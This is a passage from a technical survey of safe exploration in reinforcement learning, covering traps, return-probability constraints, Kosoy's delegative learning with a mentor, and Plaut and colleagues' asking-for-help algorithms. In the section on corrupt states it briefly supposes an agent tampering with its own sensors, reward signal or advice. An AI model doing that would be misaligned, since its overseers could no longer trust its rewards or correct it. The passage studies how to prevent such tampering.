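The penalty is zero if the agent knows what the action does and negative otherwise. The true probability of return is at least the probability in the averaged MDP plus all the penalties along the way. This holds because the chance of getting home from any state lies between 0 and 1. If the agent is 10 percentage points less likely to reach some state than in the averaged MDP, its chance of getting home falls by at most 10 points.

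For a door that is unlocked with probability q, the penalty per push is −2q(1 − q). At q = 0.8 that is −0.32. Opening the door in the averaged MDP takes 1.25 pushes on average, so the penalties add up to −0.4 and the bound on the probability of return is 0.6. The true probability is 0.8, so the method estimates the risk of failure at twice its true value. Moldovan and Abbeel found the same factor of two in their experiments.

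The algorithm has two steps:

1. It finds the return policy with the highest bound from each state.
2. It finds the exploration policy that collects the most reward and exploration bonus, subject to the condition that the bound on the probability of return is at least δ.

The exploration bonus can come from an existing method such as R-max. The second step often produces a policy that chooses randomly among several actions, and in tests this made the agent wander. The agent therefore takes the safest of the proposed actions. It then updates its belief with what it observed and plans again.

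In the published algorithm, each new plan treats the agent's current state as home. The level δ therefore applies to one plan at a time and does not limit the risk over the whole run. An agent that follows 35 separate plans, each with a 2 per cent chance of no return, has about an even chance of getting stuck. Once the agent is stuck in a pit, its next plan treats the pit as home, much as the guarantees in discounted MDPs are measured from wherever the agent has ended up.

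### Cliffs and craters

The first experiment used a grid of squares with heights from 1 to 5. The agent could go down any drop but climb only one level at a time. It considered all five heights equally likely for a square it had not seen, and it saw the heights of neighbouring squares when it entered a square. This ability to look ahead is essential, because an agent that can learn about a step only by taking it faces the same problem as in Worlds A and B.

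On one map, the cautious agent put off a step until exploring elsewhere revealed a way back from it. A version of R-max without the safety constraint got stuck on its third move. Moldovan and Abbeel repeated the comparison on random maps, from 1,000 maps of 10 × 10 squares to 20 maps of 40 × 40. The safety constraint increased the share of the map that the agent uncovered, because without it the agent could get stuck and stop exploring.

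The second experiment simulated a rover on a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, divided into 20-metre squares. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only those of up to 5 degrees. It started with height data from a satellite and could measure the terrain ahead, less accurately at greater distances. The table shows how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy, in 15,000 steps.

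| Safety level δ | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that applied a level of 0.98 to the averaged MDP, without the penalties, did equally badly, so the problem with the locked door also matters in practice. The rover with δ = 0.70 learned the most on this terrain, but 0.70 is not necessarily the right level for a real mission, where losing the rover would be far worse than leaving a few squares unmapped.

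### Goals that require a one-way step

The rule treats every irreversible step as a danger, including useful ones. A robot that saws a plank or drops a letter into a postbox cannot restore the state it started from. In Bartlett and Tewari's example, where an absorbing state gives a reward of 1 per step instead of 0.9, an agent with a high safety level would avoid the better state because it could not return. Kosoy's trap-free test allows such a step because it compares long-run rewards.

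A designer could leave harmless changes out of the state description, so that sawing a plank no longer counts as leaving home. But the agent would then miss any harm that such a change does cause. Moldovan and Abbeel mention that their method can use other constraints, including a minimum for expected total reward, which would allow a one-way step if the agent expected to benefit from it.

### When a prior is learnable

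An agent that cares about reward needs a test of whether its prior lets it learn enough without ruining itself. Let V(h) be the best value obtainable in world h, on a scale from 0 to 1, and V(h, π) the value of policy π there. If the prior gives world h the probability ζ(h), the Bayesian regret of π is the sum over all worlds of

ζ(h) × (V(h) − V(h, π)).

A prior is learnable if the agent can choose a policy for each γ so that the Bayesian regret goes to zero as γ approaches 1. As in the trap-free test, temporary losses do not count.

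According to *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, this is equivalent to low regret in every world, provided there are at most countably many worlds and each has positive probability. For example, if a world has probability 0.01 and the Bayesian regret is 0.0001, the regret in that world cannot exceed 0.01. The essay calls such priors "non-dogmatic". This requirement is weaker than the name suggests, because Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior also gives every computable environment a positive probability.

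If a prior is learnable, Bayes-optimal agents learn it. Any prior over rows of slot machines is learnable, and so is any prior over communicating environments with finitely many states, even if the agent observes the state only partly.

Now suppose the agent is 99 per cent sure that it is in World A and gives World B the remaining 1 per cent. Its best policy is to choose action a, which loses nothing in World A and everything in World B. The Bayesian regret is

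0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

for every discount factor. It never goes to zero, so the prior is unlearnable, even though the agent is almost certainly right.

An action that safely reveals which world is real makes the prior learnable. Suppose that inspecting takes one step and gives no reward. Over T steps, the agent loses one point by inspecting first and 0.01 × T points on average by choosing *a* immediately. Inspecting is therefore better for any horizon longer than 100 steps, and the loss from inspecting, as a share of the total, is 1/T, which approaches zero as T grows. Even if the inspection gives the right answer only nine times out of ten, the agent can repeat it, and the number of repetitions needed grows only with the logarithm of the horizon.

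The prior is learnable only if the agent knows that inspecting is safe. If inspecting has a 0.1 per cent chance of leading to a permanent reward of zero, a Bayes-optimal agent with a long horizon still inspects, because the alternative carries a 1 per cent risk. Its average loss falls to 0.1 per cent and stays there, so the prior is again unlearnable.

In the online discussion of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, one reader argued that people deal with suspected traps by running the easiest and least risky test available, much as they might poke an unfamiliar object with a stick. The reader reasoned that such tests are possible because a theory that predicts a disaster usually predicts some harmless effect too. The method requires a world regular enough for harmless effects to provide evidence about dangerous ones, and the reader conceded that it works less well for some modern dangers than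 for older ones such as snakes.

An environment can be learnable and still take a long time to learn. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) describes one with no traps, in which the agent gets a reward only after entering the right password and has to start again after each wrong one. If the password has 20 binary digits, an agent that knows it can get from any state to any other within about 40 steps. Without knowing it, the agent needs about 524,000 guesses on average, or about 10 million steps, to find it.

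### The difficulty of planning with traps

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a research programme for a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, Kosoy writes that traps make it NP-hard to approximate a Bayes-optimal policy, even for a small number of deterministic MDPs with few states. Without traps, an agent can approach Bayes-optimality in polynomial time for some priors, such as those over small MDPs. Kosoy has also claimed that just checking whether a given prior is learnable is NP-hard.

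These statements concern the worst case, and many particular priors are easy, as the inspection example shows. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* takes it as established that Bayes-optimal planning is hard and asks how closely an efficient algorithm could approximate the best policy. That question is still open. The problem might also belong to a class considered even harder, which Kosoy thinks would make good approximation results much less likely.

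### The expanding safety envelope

Kosoy's response is to look for types of priors for which a computer can easily check learnability. The proposed "expanding safety envelope" starts from actions that the agent knows to be safe and uses what it learns from them to identify more. Each possible world comes with a list of safe state-action pairs. Every action on the list must pass the trap-free test, and for every state the list must include an action that is optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1. The procedure works as follows:

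1. The agent considers only the actions that are on the list in every world it still thinks possible.
2. It chooses among these actions at random until it has settled into a set of states that it keeps revisiting. If it reaches a state where no action is certainly safe, the procedure fails.
3. It learns the effects of its actions within that set and rules out the worlds that predicted different effects.
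4. With fewer worlds left, more actions may be safe in all of them. The agent adds these and repeats the process until it finds no more.

Suppose a robot stands in a lobby with two doors, one of which opens onto a deep shaft. The other door leads to two lifts, one of which will fall, so there are four possible arrangements. A window in the lobby shows what is behind the doors, and a panel behind the safe door shows which lift works.

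| What the robot has seen | Arrangements still possible | New actions that are safe in all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | waiting, looking through the window |
| The view through the window | 2 | going through the good door, reading the panel |
| The panel | 1 | taking the working lift |

The good door can lock behind the robot, since the list can include one-way steps that preserve the best long-run reward. If there is no panel, each lift is deadly in one of the two remaining arrangements, so the robot stays on the ground floor permanently. Kosoy therefore suggests comparing the agent with the best policy that uses only discoverable safe actions. The robot does well by that standard, even though it never gets upstairs.

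A planner can check in advance whether the procedure will fail and which sets of states the agent may settle into. Kosoy argues that this check takes only polynomial time, because each possible world has at most as many sets to track as it has states.

Requiring an action to be safe in every possible world is strict. If the prior includes one strange world in which waiting in the lobby is deadly, waiting no longer counts as safe, and the robot may have no permitted action. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* acknowledges that with a rich prior, an agent can discover new safe actions only approximately. Kosoy hopes for a weaker guarantee, under which the agent performs well once its beliefs come close to a prior that the procedure can handle.

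The envelope is a research proposal. Kosoy's open questions include what regret bounds it could provide and whether an algorithm can find the most probable set of worlds for which the procedure works. Kosoy speculates that finding the best set may be infeasible but that an algorithm could find one nearly as good.

### Errors that are reversible but expensive

The same idea might help with quasi-traps, errors that are reversible but slow to reverse. A single quasi-trap weakens the whole guarantee in bounds that depend on the diameter, such as UCRL2's, even if the agent could easily avoid it.

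In the earlier two-state example with a return probability of 0.001, UCRL2 loses about 50,000 points by trying action b. An agent that could find out where b leads by inspecting it for one step would lose half a point. Kosoy conjectures that applying the safety envelope to quasi-traps would give much better regret bounds and let agents learn from less data, including within a single episode.

Kosoy also proposes a general rule that an agent should be optimistic when it can resolve its uncertainty while losing little, and pessimistic when it would lose a lot by finding out. Such an agent would try an unfamiliar slot machine but would not go through an unfamiliar door that might lock behind it. UCRL2 and R-max are optimistic in both cases.

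The rule is not Bayes-optimal, as Kosoy acknowledges. Suppose a safe action gives half a point per step, while a risky one has a 99 per cent chance of giving a full point per step for ever and a 1 per cent chance of giving nothing for ever. The agent can learn which outcome it would get only by taking the risky action. A pessimistic agent therefore takes the safe action and earns 0.5 per step, while a Bayes-optimal agent takes the risky one and earns 0.99 per step on average. Kosoy suggests that the rule may still be a good enough approximation, but this is a conjecture.

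More recently, Kosoy has placed the problem of traps within a theory of "metacognitive" agents. These agents can run programs as well as act in the world, and learn about computations from the results. Running most programs does no lasting harm, so an agent can safely use trial and error to improve its planning. In the funding proposal *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy names this theory as a main focus of her research group and lists navigating traps among the things it could explain. The theory mainly addresses the difficulty of computing a good plan, which is not the obstacle in Worlds A and B.

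### Starting from a safe policy

A designer can also give the agent a complete policy that is safe but not very good. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm that improves on such a policy without ever exceeding a safety limit. Dangerous behaviour, such as hitting an obstacle, incurs a cost, and the expected discounted cost of each episode must stay below a budget d. The starting policy can come from a simulator or from recorded data.

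Before each action, the agent adds up

(cost so far) + (pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if it takes the action and then follows the safe policy).

If the sum is below d, the agent takes the action; otherwise it follows the safe policy. With a budget of 10 and a cost so far of 6, it may take an action with an estimated further cost of 3 but not one with an estimate of 5. The estimate comes from a learned model of the environment and includes a penalty wherever the model is uncertain, so the agent switches to the safe policy earlier in unfamiliar situations.

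Between episodes, the agent trains inside its learned model, where it can try dangerous actions without harm. A simulated run ends as soon as the safe policy would take over, and the agent then receives a cautious estimate of the reward that policy would earn from there. It therefore learns to avoid triggering the safe policy when it can safely earn more without it. It also gets a bonus for visiting uncertain parts of the environment, and the data it collects there reduce the penalties and allow it to take more actions.

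Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent stays within the budget in every episode and has sublinear regret if the problem is simple enough. The proof makes four assumptions:

- Random disturbances follow a bell curve.
- The effects of actions, the rewards and the costs change smoothly from one state to the next, with known limits on how fast they can change.
- The true dynamics belong to a known class of functions, with a known limit on their complexity.
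- The starting policy stays within the budget in every model that the agent initially considers possible.

The smoothness assumption lets the agent draw conclusions about a nearby action without taking it.

In each of five simulated tasks, SOOPER started from a policy trained under altered physics and stayed within the safety limit throughout learning. It earned at least about as much reward as every competing method that also stayed within the limit. In five runs on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres, SOOPER ended up earning about twice as much reward as its starting policy and stayed within the limit throughout.

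The limit applies to the expected cost, so it can allow an occasional disaster. If a crash costs 100 and the budget is 1, a policy that crashes in 1 per cent of episodes meets the limit (ignoring discounting), but it has a 63 per cent chance of crashing at least once in 100 episodes. SOOPER also relies on a reset after each episode. Wendl and colleagues list stricter limits for particular states and learning from a single run without resets as problems for future research.

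## Delegative reinforcement learning: low regret with a mentor who never enters traps

Kosoy points out that someone already has the necessary knowledge for any task that people can do, but that much of it is intuitive and hard to formalise. A designer who cannot write down how to avoid a danger, either as a prior or as a complete policy, can instead keep a mentor available while the agent learns. In delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can hand single decisions to a mentor who never enters traps. Kosoy proved that this is enough for sublinear regret in one unbroken run, even if the environment contains traps, and knew of no earlier regret bound for such a setting.

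### Acting or delegating

The environment is an MDP with finitely many states. In each round, the agent either takes an action itself or delegates. If it delegates, the mentor chooses an action, which has the same effect as if the agent had taken it, and the agent sees both the choice and the new state. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and depend only on the state. Delegating has no penalty in itself, so the theory limits the number of delegations separately.

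The mentor need not be good at the task. Kosoy calls a mentor ε-sane if two conditions hold in every state:

- The mentor takes only trap-free actions, which preserve the best long-run value.
- With a probability above ε, the mentor takes an action that is optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1.

A mentor with ε = 0.1 may waste almost nine actions out of ten, as long as none of them does permanent harm. The condition on optimal actions excludes mentors so cautious that they never take the best action, because the agent could not learn from them that this action is safe.

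An agent that always delegates to such a mentor avoids every trap but may get very little reward. Suppose one of four slot machines gives a point per pull and the others give nothing. No machine is a trap, so a mentor who picks one at random is ε-sane for any ε below 1/4. The agent would then average a quarter of a point per step, and its shortfall of three quarters of a point per step relative to the best machine would never shrink. To do better, it has to learn from the mentor which actions are safe and work out for itself which of them are good.

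### The algorithm

The agent starts with N equally likely hypotheses. Each one combines a model of the environment with a model of the mentor, which gives the probability that the mentor would take each action in each state. The algorithm is a variant of Thompson sampling with two parameters, an interval length T and a threshold η.

1. The agent draws a hypothesis and follows the best policy under it for T steps.
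2. Before each step, it checks the policy's action against every hypothesis it has not ruled out. If the mentor might take that action under all of them, the agent takes it. If there is even one under which the mentor would never take it, the agent delegates.
3. After each step, it updates the probabilities using the new state and, if it delegated, the mentor's choice.
4. It discards every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below η. If it discards the one it was following, it spends the rest of the interval taking any action that passes the check, and it delegates when none does.

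The check uses only the agent's models, so it does not take up the mentor's time. It keeps the agent safe as long as the true hypothesis remains on the list, because any action that passes is then one the real mentor might take, and the real mentor never enters a trap.

In Worlds A and B, a single delegation is enough. A sane mentor always takes action a in World A and action b in World B. Whichever world the agent draws, it proposes an action that the mentor would never take in the other world, so it delegates. The mentor's choice identifies the world and is the right move, so the agent loses nothing.

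In a harder case, action a gives half a point per step, while action b leads permanently to either a full point per step (the treasure) or nothing (the trap). Suppose the mentor takes b one time in ten if it leads to the treasure, and never if it leads to the trap. An agent that draws the trap hypothesis takes a without asking. An agent that draws the treasure hypothesis would take b, but b fails the check, so it delegates and reaches the treasure if the mentor takes b.

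If the mentor takes a instead, the probability of the treasure hypothesis falls, from 50 to 47 per cent the first time. With η = 0.001, the agent discards the hypothesis after 66 such choices in a row and takes a from then on. If the treasure does exist, there is a 0.1 per cent chance that the mentor makes these 66 choices anyway, and the agent then gives up half of the available reward for ever. Without the threshold, the hypothesis would always keep some probability, and the agent would go on delegating from time to time.

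### Why the agent eventually stops asking

The agent delegates only when its hypotheses disagree about what the mentor might do. Under the hypothesis it has drawn, the mentor takes the proposed action with a probability above ε. Under some other hypothesis, the mentor never takes it. Both hypotheses have a probability of at least η, since the agent would otherwise have discarded them. Watching the mentor therefore provides information, and Kosoy shows that the expected gain is at least of order ηε per delegation. (The same holds when the agent delegates because no action passes the check.) The agent's initial uncertainty is only ln N, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order

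ln N / (ηε).

This argument fails if the agent discards the true hypothesis, which happens with probability at most (N − 1)η. The proof therefore first analyses an imaginary environment in which a signal reveals the true hypothesis whenever the agent is about to discard it. The real and imaginary environments differ by an amount of order ηN, which becomes part of the regret bound.

### The regret bound

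The regret, averaged over the N hypotheses, is at most a constant times the sum of four terms. Regret is normalised so that losing all reward counts as 1. A is the number of actions.

| Term | Where the loss comes from |
|---|---|
| ηN | discarding the true hypothesis |
| t/T | ending an interval in a worse state, though one the agent can recover from |
| √((1 − γ) T ln N / η) | following a wrong hypothesis while learning |
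| (1 − γ) T ln N (1/ε + A) / η² | mediocre choices by the mentor |

The parameter t is the fastest rate at which the best value of any state changes with γ, averaged over the hypotheses. It measures how much reward the agent can lose through a recoverable error and is closely related to the bias span. In the earlier two-state example, where the agent returns from the bad state with probability p per step, t is 1/(2p), which is 5 at p = 0.1 and 500 at p = 0.001.

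At p = 0, however, the bad state has value zero for every γ, so its value does not change and t is zero. Real traps therefore do not make this bound infinite, although they do make bounds based on the diameter infinite. The mentor keeps the agent out of real traps. Quasi-traps still weaken the bound because a sane mentor may enter them.

A larger η saves delegations but makes it more likely that the agent discards the truth. A longer interval reduces the loss at the end of each interval, but the agent then follows each wrong hypothesis for longer. Kosoy balances these effects by letting η shrink as (1 − γ)^(1/4) and T grow as (1 − γ)^(−1/4). For γ close enough to 1, the regret under any single hypothesis is then below

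C × (N⁶ ln N (1/ε + A)(t + 1))^(1/4) × (1 − γ)^(1/4),

where C is a constant that the paper does not calculate. The probability of more than K delegations is at most C times the sum of

(N⁶ ln N (1/ε + A)(t + 1))^(1/4) × (1 − γ)^(1/4)

and

(1/K) × (N⁶ (ln N)³ (1/ε + A)³ / (1 − γ))^(1/4).

If n is the horizon 1/(1 − γ), the number of steps that matter to the agent, the total loss in points grows as n^(3/4) and the number of delegations as n^(1/4). Both become small relative to n as n grows, but the loss grows faster than UCRL2's regret, which is about √n in environments without traps.

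### An example with ten hypotheses

Suppose there are 10 hypotheses and 4 actions, with ε = 0.1, t = 1 and C set to 1. The expression in the first bracket is

10⁶ × 2.3 × 14 × 2 ≈ 64 million,

and its fourth root is about 90. No agent can have a normalised regret above 1, so the bound gives no information until the horizon exceeds 64 million steps. The table shows how it improves with longer horizons. The last column uses the exact form of the bound on expected delegations, which contains no unknown constant. It is an average over the ten hypotheses and assumes that the agent does not discard the true one.

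| Horizon in steps | Threshold η | Interval T | Regret below | Expected delegations, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | 0.01 | 20 | 1 | 6,100 |
| 1 billion | 0.005 | 40 | 0.5 | 12,000 |
| 640 billion | 0.001 | 200 | 0.1 | 61,000 |

A robot that makes one decision per second takes two years to complete 64 million steps and about 20,000 years to complete 640 billion. It rarely needs the mentor, delegating 61,000 times in 640 billion steps, or about once every 10 million steps.

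Most of the waiting time comes from the factor N⁶. With two hypotheses instead of ten, the bound becomes informative after about 1,200 steps, and with twenty it takes 5.4 billion steps. These figures are only what the proof can guarantee, and the agent may learn much faster. In Worlds A and B, the agent needs to delegate only once, whatever the horizon.

### What the agent must know in advance

The agent's list of hypotheses must include the true environment together with a correct model of the mentor. The list must also be finite, and even a finite list can make the bound impractically large. If the agent is unsure about 20 independent yes-or-no facts, it has about a million hypotheses, and with the other numbers unchanged the bound requires more than 10³⁸ steps. Kosoy left bounds based on the number of states and actions, rather than hypotheses, to future work. The theorem also assumes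 that the agent knows the reward of every state, because all the hypotheses share one reward function.

The designer must choose the discount factor before the run begins because η and T depend on it. An agent tuned for a horizon of a billion steps is not guaranteed to have ever-smaller losses if it runs longer.

The agent has some protection against a hypothesis that predicts everything correctly for a long time and then implies that a disastrous action is best. If the true hypothesis is still on the agent's list, the agent delegates instead of taking that action, because under the true hypothesis the mentor would never take it.

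### Mentors who are only nearly safe

The strictest requirement is that the mentor never enter a trap from any state, including states a competent person would never get into. Even a well-meaning mentor could fail to meet it. If the agent has built a dangerous machine, a mentor who does not recognise the danger may switch it on.

Even a mentor who makes only one fatal slip in a million decisions has about a 6 per cent chance of making one during 61,000 delegations. The algorithm has a worse problem if the agent's models include the possibility of slips. Under those models, the mentor might take any action with some tiny probability, so every action passes the check and the agent never delegates. It becomes an ordinary Thompson sampler, which enters traps. A designer could require the mentor's probability for an action to exceed some small level, but the theorem doesn't cover that version.

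In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, an earlier online version of the work, Kosoy (2017) called the requirement that the mentor never enter traps unrealistic for people in the real world. The requirement also makes the theory unsuitable for the use that interested Kosoy most, an AI system that prevents catastrophes, because it assumes the mentor can already avoid all of them.

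A later variant divides states into safe and dangerous ones, and requires the mentor to avoid every trap only in safe states. In a dangerous state, a catastrophe may occur at any step with a small probability δ, and the mentor may also make fatal errors at about that rate. According to *New paper* (2019), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supported the research, an agent of this kind can prevent catastrophes that the mentor could not prevent alone.

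Suppose someone can end a danger by entering a 40-bit code and confirming it, but confirming a wrong code is fatal. The mentor can recognise the right code but can search for it only by entering digits at random. There are about a trillion codes, so even if δ is one in 100 million, a catastrophe is almost certain before the mentor finds the right one. The agent, however, has a short list of possible codes. It can enter one and delegate the confirmation to the mentor, who will probably refuse if the code is wrong.

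The guarantee for this example is weak. With n digits, and δ and the horizon adjusted to n, the bound on the agent's probability of catastrophe falls only as n^(−1/4). Ignoring constants, the bound is 40 per cent for 40 digits. The agent also needs the right code on its list from the start, so its advantage over the mentor comes from both its prior and the algorithm.

### Earlier versions and corrupt states

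The first version, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the mentor a larger role, because the mentor knew the environment and the reward function and the agent knew neither. The theory covered general environments, not only MDPs, and regret grew as n^(2/3), slightly better than the later rate. But the mentor had to be more likely to choose the best action than any other. In 2017, Kosoy restricted the theory to finite MDPs with visible rewards so that a merely sane mentor would be enough. That version also covers countably infinite sets of hypotheses, but gives no regret rate for them.

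The 2017 version includes "corrupt" states, in which neither the reward signal nor the mentor is reliable. An agent might enter one by tampering with its own sensors. The regret bound keeps the same form if the mentor's actions never lead from an uncorrupted state to a corrupt one and some near-optimal action also avoids corruption. MIRI describes this as ensuring that nothing ever tampers with the agent's reward or advice, but "ever" is too strong because the agent has a small chance of discarding the true hypothesis. MIRI adds that the same protection applies to harmful changes the agent might make to itself.

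Michael Cohen, whose work on asymptotic optimality was discussed earlier, commented that the 2017 result seemed to apply only to ergodic MDPs, because one proof assumes that every state is reachable from the initial state. The objection fails because this assumption excludes only states that the agent can never enter, such as the impossible positions in the taxi problem. It allows traps, which the agent can reach from the initial state but cannot leave, and nothing in the proof requires that the agent be able to return.

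### Asking for a trial run instead of advice

In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, the agent can request a roll-out, a trial run of a policy it specifies, instead of asking a mentor what to do. The paper's algorithm requests roll-outs only when it needs them. In a large class of multichain MDPs, a measure called active regret grows as √n over n steps, and the roll-outs contain only about ln n transitions in total. Ignoring constants, that is 28 transitions in a trillion steps, compared with 1,000 delegations for the delegative agent, whose delegations grow as n^(1/4). On small grid worlds, the algorithm did better than R-max and UCRL.

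In Worlds A and B, a roll-out of action b would show the agent where b leads, so nobody would need to know beforehand which action was safe. But this requires a way to run the policy without suffering the consequences, such as in an accurate simulator or on an expendable machine. A surgeon cannot safely test an incision on the patient, but an experienced colleague may know that it would be fatal. Delegation suits problems like this, where people have reliable knowledge of the dangers and nobody can run a harmless trial.

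## Asking for help in unfamiliar states: the algorithms of Plaut and co-authors

Kosoy's delegative agent and the roll-out algorithm both need an environment with finitely many states, where the agent can eventually get help with every one of them. A self-driving car never meets exactly the same traffic twice, so it has to judge whether its situation is close enough to one in which it already knows what to do. Benjamin Plaut and co-authors have proved two results about agents of this kind. The first, in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), is for an agent whose only aim is to avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (final version 2026) extends the result to an agent that must also earn reward in a multichain MDP.

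### Multiplying the chances of survival

In the catastrophe model, the agent sees an input at each step and either chooses an action or queries the mentor, who then acts for it. An action's payoff is the probability that it causes no catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened before. So the probability of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run is the product of all the payoffs.

Small risks compound quickly when payoffs are multiplied. An agent with a payoff of 0.999 at every step has about a 37 per cent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of surviving 1,000 steps and about a 0.005 per cent chance of surviving 10,000.

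Regret here is the mentor's probability of survival minus the agent's. Sublinear regret, the usual goal, is far too weak for this purpose. The table shows what happens to an agent with a perfectly safe mentor over T steps, at three levels of risk per step.

| Risk per step | Sum of the risks | Survival over 10,000 steps | Survival over 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√T | √T | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | less than 10⁻⁴³⁴ |
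| 1/T | 1 | 37% | 37% |
| 1/T^1.25 | 1/T^0.25 | 90% | 97% |

In the top row, the sum of the risks is sublinear, so the average risk goes to zero, yet catastrophe is practically certain. The agent becomes safe only if the sum itself goes to zero as T grows.

The sum of risks is smaller for a longer horizon because the designer sets the algorithm's parameters for a particular T, and an agent that has to last longer is more careful from the first step. The sum never shrinks during a run, since an agent cannot take back a risk it has already taken.

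The agent never observes its payoffs, because in reality people see only whether a catastrophe has happened, not how likely it was. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers.

### Borrowing advice from similar situations

An agent that wants to stop asking must be able to reuse old answers. Let μ(x, a) be the payoff of action a for input x, and let m(x) be the mentor's action there. Plaut and colleagues assume that for some constant L and any two inputs x and x′,

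|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′).

They call this local generalization. If L = 2 and the agent follows advice the mentor gave for a situation 0.01 away, the risk at that step rises by at most two percentage points. The condition compares two actions in the same situation x, so x can be much more dangerous than x′, as long as the advice for x′ is nearly as good in x as the right advice.

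### Why a few questions are not enough in general

Even with local generalization, rarely asking for help does not work with every mentor. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of queries is sublinear in T, the worst-case expected regret goes to 1, which means the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid.

The proof divides the interval from 0 to 1 into f equal sections, draws inputs uniformly from it, and gives the agent two possible actions. In each section, one action is safe, while the other carries a risk that rises from zero at the edges to L/(2f) in the middle. Since both actions are safe at the edges, the safe action can differ from one section to the next without violating local generalization. By querying, the agent learns which action is safe in the current section but nothing about the others. If there are many more sections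 than queries, the agent has to guess in most of them, and it guesses wrong about half the time.

The number of sections, f, must also be much smaller than T, because the risk in each section shrinks as f grows. With L = 1 and f = T, even an agent that was always wrong would have about a 78 per cent chance of surviving. The proof therefore sets f to √(gT), where g is the largest number of queries the agent makes.

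Suppose the agent runs for a million steps with 100 queries and L = 1, which gives 10,000 sections. Each wrong action carries a risk of at most 1 in 20,000, but the agent takes about 495,000 of them, so its probability of survival is about four in a million. Knowing L and the whole input sequence in advance would not help the agent.

The paper's abstract describes the alternative as querying "constantly", but the theorem rules out only sublinear querying, so it does not cover an agent that asks for help on 1 per cent of its steps forever.

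### What works when the mentor's policy is simple

The mentor's policy in this proof has more switches between actions as the horizon grows, and no short rule describes it. For simpler mentors, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret goes to zero with a sublinear number of queries. The agent must know a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and the class must be simple by one of two measures.

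The VC dimension of a class of policies with two actions is the largest number of inputs to which the policies can assign the actions in every possible combination. The rules "brake if the obstacle is closer than c metres", for all values of c, have a VC dimension of 1, since no such rule brakes for a distant obstacle and drives on towards a nearer one. The Littlestone dimension is the number of errors that an opponent who chooses the inputs can force on the best possible learner. It is infinite for the braking rules, because the opponent can always choose another distance between those where the mentor is known to brake and those where the mentor is known to drive on.

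A finite Littlestone dimension is enough for any sequence of inputs. A finite VC dimension is also enough if the inputs are "smoothed". This means that the opponent chooses a probability distribution for each input, and no set of inputs may be more than 1/σ times as likely as under a fixed baseline, such as the uniform distribution. With σ = 0.1 and a uniform baseline, a region that covers a thousandth of the input space has at most a 1 per cent chance of containing any given input.

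The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight. (If the class is infinite, it uses a finite selection that approximates the class closely.) At each step:

1. With a small probability, the agent queries the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.
2. Otherwise, it draws a policy at random according to the weights and looks at the action that this policy proposes.
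3. It finds the nearest earlier input at which it asked for help because of unfamiliarity and the mentor took that same action. If this input is too far away, it asks for help again.
4. If the input is close enough, the agent takes the proposed action.

The agent therefore acts without asking only if the mentor took the same action in a nearby query. Suppose a car has asked about an obstacle 20 metres away and the mentor braked. If the car now proposes to drive on towards an obstacle at 21 metres, it asks again unless the mentor drove on in another nearby case.

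The random queries limit the number of steps at which the agent's action differs from the mentor's, and the distance rule limits the loss from each difference to L times the permitted distance. The regret is at most the number of differences multiplied by this maximum loss. For inputs with n dimensions, the best choice of distance gives a regret of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and about T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) queries, ignoring logarithms and constants. For n = 1 and a million steps, these formulas give a regret of 0.01 and 100,000 queries.

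For inputs on a line, Plaut and colleagues also give an algorithm with explicit constants. It divides the line into buckets of length 1/g, asks once in each bucket it visits, and repeats the answer there. After T/g steps in one bucket, it splits the bucket in half and makes sure that it has an answer for each half. If the mentor's policy has at most K segments with a constant action and the inputs span a distance D, then

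queries ≤ (D + 4) × g and regret ≤ 2LKT/g².

For a braking rule, K is 2. With L = 1, D = 1, a million steps and g = 10,000, the agent asks at most 50,000 times, and its survival probability is at most four percentage points below the mentor's. Doubling g doubles the limit on queries and divides the limit on regret by four. Both limits hold for any sequence of inputs, even though braking rules have infinite Littlestone dimension and therefore cannot be learned in the standard model without a mentor.

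### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

A robot that never leaves its charging station may avoid every catastrophe but be useless. In the MDP version, the mentor and the agent start from the same state and act separately for T steps. Regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's, so if the agent enters a trap, regret includes the reward it loses at every later step. There are no resets, and the number of states can be infinite.

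Plaut and colleagues reach this problem through three reductions, each using a solution to an easier problem to solve a harder one.

1. They start with an algorithm that predicts the mentor's action and sees the right answer after every step. When the class contains the mentor's policy, such an algorithm makes at most d errors if the Littlestone dimension is d, or on the order of d log T + 1/σ errors if the VC dimension is d and the inputs are smoothed. They then let it see the answer only on a random k of the T steps on average. The expected number of errors is at most T/k times the limit for k steps with full information.
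2. They add the distance rule, with a permitted distance ε. Each remaining error now costs at most Lε, which gives a limit R on the sum of the added risks.
3. They run the same algorithm in the MDP without changing it. The expected loss of reward is at most (T + 1) × R, provided that rewards satisfy local generalization too. A variant of the argument does without that condition.

The last reduction depends on splitting the regret into two parts. Both parts use a hypothetical total, which is the sum of the rewards the mentor's action would have earned in each state the agent visits. State-based regret is the mentor's total reward on its own path minus this hypothetical total. Action-based regret is the hypothetical total minus the reward the agent actually earned.

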